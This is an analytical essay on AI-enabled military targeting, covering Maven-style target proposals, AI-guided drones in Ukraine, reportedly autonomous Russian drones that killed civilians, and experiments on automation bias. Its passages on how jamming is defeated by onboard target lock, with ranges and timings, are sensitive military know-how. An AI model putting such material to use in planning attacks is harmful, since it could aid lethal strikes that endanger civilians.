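A correct label settles more about whether to attack a tank than about whether to attack a person. An enemy tank in use is almost by definition a military target, though people near it may make an attack unlawful. A man with a high score may have left the group, be wounded or be trying to surrender. He also may not be where his phone is. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that software can identify an enemy combatant correctly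 and still miss the circumstances that should make a soldier hold fire.

They also give an example in which human approval works well. Software flags a man as a threat, but a person looks at the video, sees that he is unarmed and prevents the mistake. This works because the video is independent evidence and takes only a moment to understand. A score built from thousands of phone records comes with no such evidence. To check it properly, an analyst would need to look into the man's life, which could take hours and would use up most of the time the software had saved.

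### Relieving overload or moving it

Maven's supporters reasonably argue that the software can spare civilians. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and according to Kraus, one member of its team later claimed that the victims would have lived if the military had deployed Maven's software on drone cameras sooner. Software that spotted the children near the car might have stopped the attack. But the central mistake was taking an aid worker's car for a bomber's, and a program that correctly labelled it "car" would not have prevented that. As in Uruzgan, the people watching had trouble working out what the objects meant.

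The software spares the analyst from watching empty roads for 11 hours, but it also finds more possible targets, and each one needs a decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes a common worry that decision-support systems strengthen both automation bias and a bias towards acting. An officer with a long queue has a practical reason to give in to both, because approving a proposal takes one click while rejecting it may require an explanation. Laboratory experiments have measured how far people rely on such advice, but few reproduce a queue of hundreds of people whom the user may kill.

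The effect on the reviewer depends mostly on how many targets commanders want. Suppose a cell of 20 people works a 12-hour day, for a total of 240 staff hours. With 100 proposals a day, the cell can spend nearly two and a half staff hours on each. With 5,000, the capacity reported for Maven in 2026, it has less than three minutes of staff time for each, including any discussion. The cell would need about 70 people to give each of those 5,000 proposals even ten minutes of one person's attention. A commander could use the same software to attack the same number of targets as before and check each one more thoroughly, but the reported Israeli and American figures suggest that commanders have mainly used it to attack more targets.

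Decision-support systems also complicate Arkin's argument, because they keep overloaded people in place and give them the new task of checking a machine's conclusions at the machine's pace. If these people approve nearly everything, someone can argue that their approval adds nothing and that the machine may as well decide alone. General Chris Donahue, who oversaw the system's early use for Ukraine, told Manson that all of this would eventually become automated. But a reviewer who has 20 seconds adds little because the time is so short, so the reviewer's poor performance is no evidence that a machine would do better than a person with enough time.

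Militaries could measure how well the reviewers catch bad proposals. Airport security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record how many the screeners notice. A targeting staff could do the same with false proposals, such as a school in place of a barracks, and count how many its officers approve at 10 proposals an hour and at 100.

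## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a pilot

Maven and Lavender propose targets, and people carry out the attacks. In Ukraine, a pilot usually picks the target and software steers the drone into it. Russia and Ukraine adopted this software mainly because radio jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone in the last few hundred metres of flight, when it most needs steering.

### Why jamming led to autonomy

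The war's most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Jammers break the link by drowning out the pilot's signal with a stronger one. Hunder's *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* reported in October 2024 that jammers had once protected only the most valuable equipment but were now common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts the reach of a portable Russian jammer at 200 to 300 metres in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

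Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a truck whose jammer reaches 250 metres. The drone needs nine seconds to cross the jammed zone. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 100 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its last course will probably miss. If software has locked on to the truck before the drone enters the zone, the drone can keep turning towards it without the pilot.

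The software also helps when nobody is jamming, because hills and buildings can block the signal. CSIS also reports delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot, during which the same truck can move up to 33 metres.

Russia's first large-scale answer to jamming was a drone that trails an optical fibre, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026). The fibre cannot be jammed, and it leaves the pilot in control until impact. This choice suggests that Russia was responding to jamming rather than to distrust of its pilots' judgement.

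The Ukrainians CSIS interviewed mentioned fatigue and stress, as Arkin does. But much of the difficulty CSIS describes is in flying the drone, such as keeping it lined up by hand with a vehicle crossing its path. CSIS also claims that software recognises targets more accurately than people do, but the figures it highlights are for distance. Software that once recognised targets from 300 metres now does so from about a kilometre in combat.

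Once a drone has locked on to its target, a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack. A drone that locks on to a truck from a kilometre away takes 36 seconds to reach it at 100 kilometres an hour. If a child walks up to the truck in that time, the drone will continue, whereas a jammed drone without the software would probably have missed. The pilot is still in the loop by the usual definition, because the pilot chose the truck.

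### Three functions at different stages

News reports often use "AI drone" for aircraft that do different things. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) distinguishes narrow functions, such as navigation and target lock, from full autonomy. The table shows the approximate status of each function in 2026.

| What the drone does without a pilot | Ukraine | Russia |
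|---|---|---|
| Navigates without satellite signals | In use, especially at long range | In use on drones and cruise missiles |
| Follows a target that a pilot has marked | In wide use | In wide use |
| Finds and chooses a target | On trial; a former minister claims kills since 2024 | On trial in combat, according to investigators of captured drones |

Drones can navigate without satellites by comparing camera pictures with stored ones, much like the Tomahawk's scene matching. Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. But the Lyutyi, reportedly used in up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still needed a person for most of its final approach when CSIS wrote about it. Some newer weapons also rely on people. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian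 air force commander who considers Russia's fast new drones dangerous because operators can change their route in flight.

The ability to follow a marked target has spread fastest. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. Ukraine now uses target-following on drones that attack supply convoys 30 to 200 kilometres away, according to RSIS (2026). РБК-Україна's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes interceptors that, once an operator marks a Russian attack drone, fly into it by themselves.

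Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, can follow a marked target. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. The standard software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background but doesn't classify it as a tank or a bus, so the pilot must do all the identifying.

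The evidence about drones that choose their own targets is much less clear. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Yet CSIS concluded in March 2025, after dozens of interviews, that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. Fedorov may have been describing drones that had locked on to a marked target, or CSIS's interviewees may not have known about the attacks or wanted to discuss them.

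*How Ukraine Weaponizes Drones to Terrorize Russian Civilians* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a Russian diplomat's allegation that Ukrainian programmers train AI to attack passenger buses. He says nearly 170 buses came under fire in 2026, but the article presents no captured software to support the allegation, and piloted drones could have carried out that many attacks.

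### Checking the claimed rise to 70 or 80%

The best-known figures for machine guidance come from CSIS, which reported in 2025 that the guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are informed estimates that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on, and some of those interviewees sell software. CSIS describes no trial that compared guided and unguided drones on the same targets.

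The size of the improvement depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS describes the improvement from guidance as three to four times, but a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. If a skilled pilot hits 40% of the time without guidance, a rise to 75% would not quite double the rate.

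CSIS adds that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine. This roughly restates the difference in hit rates, since a 12% rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all drones launched or only of those that locked onto a target. In a hypothetical case, Ukraine launches 100 guided drones. Forty crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target, 60 lock on, and 45 of those hit. The hit rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but 45% of those launched. An unguided drone that loses its link on the way would normally count as a failure, so a fair comparison has to count every launch for both kinds.

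The 80% figure circulated before CSIS published it. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV drones hit 30 to 50% of the time, with rates as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted about 80% with AI. The prediction may have been right, or people may have repeated it until it was mistaken for a measurement. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cited CSIS's figures as current a year later, without new data. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times.

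Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 tested drones from seven companies. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass, and six of the seven did.

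If every company's drones had a true hit rate of 75%, each company would pass about 84% of the time, so six passes would be unsurprising. If the true rate were 50%, six or more companies would pass in only about one in 16 such tests. The result therefore fits CSIS's estimate, at least on a test range. But the published account includes no total number of hits, no results for unguided drones, and no mention of jammers, decoys or civilian vehicles. The trial was also not independent, because the ministry had already decided to expand the technology it was testing.

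The ministry also says that the number of hits with AI guidance has risen tenfold since the start of the year. It could rise that much with no change in the hit rate if soldiers used ten times as many guided drones. Better record-keeping might also explain some of the increase. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that monthly entries in the military's main database of drone and artillery missions grew more than ninefold over the same period. The ministry has not said whether its tenfold figure comes from that database.

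The database could settle much of this, since it holds more than three million reports of drone attacks. The ministry could publish hit rates with and without guidance, broken down by type of target and by whether the enemy was jamming. No independent figures of this kind appear to be public.

### Hits on the wrong target

None of these figures includes a count of wrong targets. A hit means that the drone reached whatever the pilot marked or the software selected. If a pilot marks an ambulance and the drone strikes it, the strike counts as a hit.

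The table shows the effect of better guidance when the pilots' judgement stays the same. The hit rates are the upper ends of CSIS's two ranges, and the other figures are invented. In this example, one in 20 vehicles that the pilots mark is civilian.

| | 1,000 drones, 20% hit | 1,000 drones, 80% hit | 250 drones, 80% hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles hit | 190 | 760 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles hit | 10 | 40 | 10 |
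| Share of hits that are wrong | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Guidance does not change the last row. Guided drones can hit more civilian vehicles if commanders launch as many drones as before, or the same number if they launch fewer. Guidance could also reduce the harm from misses, because a drone that misses an army truck may hit a house.

Attacking a correctly identified army truck may still be unlawful, for instance if it is carrying wounded soldiers. Ukraine's drones therefore provide fairly good evidence that machines can steer better than stressed pilots with poor radio links, but very little evidence on whether machines will misidentify fewer targets, as Arkin claims.

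### Decoys, weather and poor cameras

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns, which cause false alarms, and camouflage real equipment, which causes misses. CSIS is inconsistent about how well software handles this. It says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but lists among current problems that decoys and camouflage confuse both the software and human operators. Developers retrain the software on new pictures as the enemy changes its tricks, so a success rate from one month may not hold in the next.

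Fog, rain, snow and darkness hide details that the software needs, and the cheap cameras on many FPV drones produce poor images even in daylight. Targets are harder to follow in towns than in open fields because towns contain more objects and more places for a target to disappear. Sending several drones with the same software does little to prevent failure, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

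An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected drones to still need operators for at least the medium term, if only to guide them to the right area before they start searching.

### Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets

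The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that entered combat in early 2025. Bondar, who also wrote CSIS's report on Ukraine, concludes that it is "likely" fully autonomous. Ukrainians who examined captured V2Us found that those from June and July 2025 could contact an operator over a mobile-phone link, but that those from October and November had no communications equipment.

The later drones had no link to an operator, which is good evidence that nobody was steering them. They could still have been flying to targets that people had picked, as a land-attack Tomahawk does. The evidence that they chose their own targets is the image-recognition software reportedly aboard and the way the drones behaved. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route near a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But the drones captured in the next two months still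 had a link, so an operator could have redirected the seven.

Russian manufacturers' claims deserve at least as much caution. The maker of the Lancet, another loitering munition, says it hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Reports of AI upgrades suggested that software might have guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably flown the Lancet. Another company has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any.

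The strongest evidence comes from an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. None of the drones transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said that one, a Molniya, had selected its own final target, most likely the station's propane tanks. It hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering there. Two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, died.

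The drones' computers were not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the list of objects the software was trained to attack. This is much better evidence of target selection than a missing antenna, although it came from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her April report had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U but had not established any deaths.

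According to the investigators, the immediate cause of the deaths was a failure to clear a building. The software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly. But people had chosen to send the drone to a petrol station and to include propane tanks in its target profile, and a tank looks the same on camera whether it supplies an army or nearby residents. More accurate recognition would not have corrected either choice.

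The same strike shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a Molniya is following a pilot's mark or selecting its own target, because the difference lies in the software. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces found a similar computer in another Russian attack drone, but the computer alone does not establish what the drone was programmed to do. If Russia encrypts the computers in future drones, investigators may have to rely on missing antennas and flight paths again.

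## Experiments that compare people, machines and the two together

In an experiment, researchers can know what every object is, so they can count both false alarms and misses. They can also give a person and a machine the same readings. Incidents from past wars can't show how often people and machines avoid mistakes, because nobody records each time a nervous crew correctly leaves an airliner alone.

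Testing Arkin's claim that machines will misidentify fewer targets than people (premise 5) requires an experiment in which both try to tell targets from bystanders. Researchers have instead mostly watched crews under heavy workload, measured how often people follow a machine's advice, and compared software with military planners.

### What overload did to Navy teams

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its laboratory had six networked personal computers that imitated the consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe early results from ten teams that each played three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf.

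The researchers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose. Friendly countries had reasons to change sides, and aircraft or ships of uncertain origin approached and ignored warnings. The aircraft then flew away, as they usually do at sea when a pilot only wants to harass a ship.

Expert observers recorded 148 errors, or about five per run. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which roughly means losing track of the overall situation. This happened 33 times, but 18 of those cases came from a single scenario, so the count depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. The laboratory setup probably caused some errors, since the teams had only about an hour's training on its computers and improved as they went along.

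Other errors closely resembled those on the Vincennes. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one they had declared hostile, even when giving orders. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers in the programme's baseline tests also confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information, which amounts to scenario fulfilment.

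The teams were not under fire, so overload and ambiguity were apparently enough to produce the errors. This supports Arkin's claim about stress and overload (premise 1) but makes fear look less essential to it. The tests can't show how often such errors lead to a wrongful attack, because the scenarios had no right or wrong outcome and the researchers scored how the teams made their decisions. For example, only one team turned its ship to see whether an approaching aircraft turned with it, which was a good test of the aircraft's intentions.

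### Better displays and better training

If people make these errors because they can't remember enough numbers, a better screen might prevent many of them without giving a machine any part of the decision. Morrison and colleagues designed a screen that plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so an officer could see a climb without remembering an earlier reading. It also listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after the Vincennes inquiry.

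Eight experienced teams tried an earlier version of the display. Each played two scenarios with it and two without, for 32 runs in all. With the display, the teams picked out significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not towards the end, when the dangerous ones may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat and spent less time asking each other for basic data.

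The improvements were mainly fewer misses and shorter delays. The researchers scored defensive actions against real threats, not shots at harmless aircraft, so the test doesn't show whether a display that makes officers quicker to defend a ship also makes them quicker to fire at an airliner. The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly and neutral craft. That is encouraging, but it is their opinion after using the display in two scenarios, and its designers ran the test.

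Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, describes another experiment in the programme, which tested training with 60 officers who worked in teams of five. The training taught them to anticipate what a busy colleague would need instead of waiting for a request. The tactical action officer, who led the team, also told the others from time to time how he saw the situation, so that they would speak up only when they had something different to report. Serfaty found that the training improved performance significantly, especially under high stress.

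In *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, Green (1994), a naval officer who took part in the same experiment, analysed results from one of its two sites. He agreed that the training worked but found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress affected performance. His site had only six teams, two of them untrained for comparison, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. "High stress" also largely meant a heavier workload, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people perform when they think a missile is coming.

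The training carries a risk too. Sharing the leader's view saves time when he is right, but most of the Vincennes's crew shared the mistaken belief that they were facing an F-14. If team members speak up only when they disagree, the silence of four people may look like agreement. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the programme's later plans for research on combining the displays with the training.

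### Following a machine's advice

The Navy's display left identification to people, whereas Patriot's computer labeled targets itself, and its crews accepted false labels. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to see how readily they accept such advice.

Each participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers varied three things at random:

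- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training
- whether its advice was right

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after its advice, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

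But switching may have been reasonable rather than biased. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested, so any mistake was in believing that description.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated good advice from bad. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

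| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not take up correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

About half of the advice was wrong, so the second row understates how persuasive bad advice was. When the researchers considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public.

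The rate in the last row, nearly half, probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion", but they counted every correct recommendation that did not lead to a switch. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included people who already had the right answer. A cadet who identified an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

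They also give the Vincennes as an example of aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this. But the official investigation found that the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves.

The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often than the public is better supported, though the cause is unclear. Cadets were much better at the task, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public and well after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Military training may explain it, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

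Neither experiment put anyone under real stress, whereas a Patriot operator who rejected a correct warning could have died. The seven-second countdown was unpleasant, but the cadets were taking a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, and they got a small course bonus for finishing it.

The survey's participants also received advice for only ten rounds, while an operator of a system like Patriot may have seen the computer be right thousands of times and had much longer to get out of the habit of checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. The survey figures may therefore be too low for the systems where automation bias matters most.

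The surveys also cannot show whether a person and a machine do better together. The researchers labelled the advice "AI" but made it right or wrong at random, so anyone with some skill at the task would have done better to ignore it. If the advice had come from software that was right 95% of the time, the same reluctance to switch answers could have lowered participants' accuracy.

### Air Force planners against software

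The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second round, held in 2025, programs recommended ways to attack targets. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the programs made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

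The programs were faster but no more accurate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, called their error rates "commensurate with human error", according to DefenseScoop. About 70% of one program's recommendations were valid, and he said a single correction would have raised this above 90%. If a program produced 6,000 solutions and 70% were valid, its users would get 1,800 bad ones. Checking all 6,000 within the hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each, so the extra options help only if the program ranks them well or people look at very few.

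In the third round, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and programs from several teams worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. Programs took under a minute, and 97% of the best program's plans were valid.

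Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the human planners tasks outside their normal work and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but also had to handle problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The planners also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data.

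Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But before timing began, people at the company with the best program had already done some of the hardest work of understanding the problem by reformatting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use.

The comparison between 48% and 97% also sets typical human performance against the best program, so by itself it doesn't show how an average program would do against the best planners, or against planners who had a day to prepare the same briefing. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the programs' outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good place to start. If a person needs several minutes to find and fix the other 20%, the time saved is less than the roughly 18 minutes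 the figures suggest.

The result still supports some of Arkin's case, because under pressure people lost information that the software kept and used to make better plans. But DASH did not test whether people or software could recognise a target. A program can find an excellent route for bombing a building that someone has wrongly identified as a barracks. Producing plans was also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' programs was ready for operational use.

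The Air Force held another DASH experiment in May 2026. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) describes it as a test of how well Air Force and Space Force battle management worked together. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, presents it as further evidence that software can handle heavy data processing while people make the decisions.

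### When the view changes

Recognition software can become much less accurate in unfamiliar conditions, as Maven's did in snow. It is more worrying when the software doesn't detect that the conditions are unfamiliar.

In a 2021 Defense One report, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, Simpson said, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. This is an officer's brief description, not a published test, and current software may do far better. It still illustrates why a test needs to measure confidence as well as accuracy.

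Overconfidence also makes sensor fusion less reliable. Suppose a program reports a missile with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. An independent sensor then gives a reading that is four times as likely from a harmless object as from a missile. The combined odds fall to 9 to 4, or about 69%, and the system still treats the object as a missile. If such reports are right only 25% of the time, the odds should have started at 1 to 3 and fallen to 1 to 12, or about 8%, which is low enough for the system to avoid the mistake.

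The cadets' habit of trusting a well-tested adviser would not protect them here, because a program that passed extensive tests at one angle may fail at another. An operator needs to know the test conditions as well as the result.

### What a fair test would need

To test Arkin's fifth premise, researchers would have to give people and software the same sensor data, with the same gaps and faults. People should have time to learn the equipment, since an hour's training is too little, and engineers should not clean up the data for the software. Some runs should pair a person with the software, because the two together may do better than the software alone, even if the software beats a person working alone.

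Counting total mistakes would be misleading. The first section's imaginary sensor made 505 mistakes in 10,000 tracks. A broken machine that labelled every track harmless would make only 100, but it would miss every attacker. A fairer method is to adjust the software until it misses the same share of hostile tracks as the people do, then compare false alarms.

Experiments should make hostile tracks as rare as they are in most air-defence work. Otherwise, people will stay unusually alert and most alarms will be right. But rare errors take a very long time to measure. As a rule of thumb, if testers see no false alarms in *n* harmless tracks, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. To show that a new system does better, testers would need about 61,500 harmless tracks without a false alarm.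 Software could replay that many from recordings, but a crew assessing one a minute would need 128 eight-hour shifts.

Testing resistance to deception requires an opposing team that knows how the software works and can change its tricks between runs. A fixed set of decoys would mostly test whether the engineers had thought of those decoys. People should face the same opponents, since a trick that defeats a camera may be obvious to a person, or the other way round.

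Stress is the hardest condition to reproduce, because experimenters can't ethically make people believe they are about to die. Researchers can add noise, fatigue, long hours of boredom and conflicting orders, and have officers answer for their decisions afterwards. The table compares the main experiments against these requirements.

| Requirement | Morrison and colleagues, displays | Kahn and colleagues, advice | DASH, third round |
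|---|---|---|---|
| Same data for person and machine | No machine working alone | No real software; advice right or wrong by chance | Same briefing, reformatted for the best program |
| Realistic stress | Heavy workload, no danger | A few seconds per aircraft, no danger | Time pressure, no danger |
| Rare targets | No, many contacts in a short time | No, ten quick identifications | Planning, not identification |
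| Deception | Unclear intentions | Hidden features, no decoys | None reported |
| Both errors counted | Mainly missed or late responses | Bad advice followed and good advice not taken up | Share of plans that were unusable |

No experiment in the table tests a person and a machine side by side and counts how many bystanders each would have attacked. DASH comes closest in that people and real software worked on the same problems under pressure. The Navy's scenarios most closely resemble the setting in which crews actually misidentify aircraft.

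Militaries could test closer to real conditions without giving a machine any power to fire. They could run identification software beside the crews of ships and air-defence batteries without showing them its output, record how the software and the crew each label every track, and compare both labels with what the object turned out to be. The crews would be under the real stress of the job, and harmless aircraft would be as common as they normally are. The method would measure false alarms well, since most civilian flights are easy to confirm afterwards. Measuring misses would take much longer, because few crews ever meet a real attacker, and an attacker who knew about the software would have no reason to reveal their best tricks before a war.

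## Would fewer mistakes justify letting a machine decide?

Experiments so far haven't settled whether machines misidentify fewer targets than people. Even if they do, Arkin's last step, from fewer misidentifications (premise 5) to giving machines the decision to fire (premise 6), needs a moral premise he doesn't list, roughly that whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide. His critics reject this premise for several reasons, and some would object even to a machine that never made a mistake.

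### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about human conduct comes from an Army mental health team that worked in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Army's announcement, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Arkin cites the team's findings that about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

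"Mistreating" included needlessly damaging property as well as hitting and kicking people. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives separate figures for the soldiers, 13% for property damage and 6% for hitting or kicking. That puts the soldiers' total above 10%, so the Army probably counted differently.

These figures measure misconduct and attitudes, so they are little evidence of how well people read sensors. A soldier who kicks a farmer usually knows the man is a farmer, so a better sensor would not have stopped him. The 17% figure is more relevant, because someone who regards everybody as an insurgent may fire on people he would otherwise spare, but it records opinions rather than actions. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops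 with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating someone.

The survey gives some support to Arkin's claim about stress. Soldiers who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, although those who saw more combat may also have had more opportunity to do so.

Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues found more hopeful results in an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders trained soldiers through discussions of 60 to 90 minutes based on clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Reports of needless property damage fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards. The share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36%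 to 59%.

The researchers had no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers may also have been less willing to admit misconduct in the survey about three months later because their own leaders had run the discussions. But if about an hour of discussion produced even half of that improvement, soldiers' conduct in 2006 doesn't show the best that people can do.

### The argument from lives saved

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that if robots can follow the laws of war better than soldiers, using them will save noncombatants and may even be a "moral imperative". He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities.

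The law professors Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban on similar grounds in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They think a ban could prevent the development of automation that would make attacks more precise and less harmful to civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they write that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

This is a powerful argument. If a machine would have recognised a bus and a tired officer did not, the passengers' families could reasonably ask why the army had left the decision to the officer. But Anderson and Waxman argue against a ban, particularly on research. An army could develop the better software and still require a person to approve each attack.

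The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks Arkin sets the wrong standard. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, a soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two could not defend himself by pointing out that others do worse. Sparrow says we may expect people never to kill civilians in these ways, even though they often fail. He says sending out a machine that is bound to fail sometimes is defensible only if the number of dead is all that matters.

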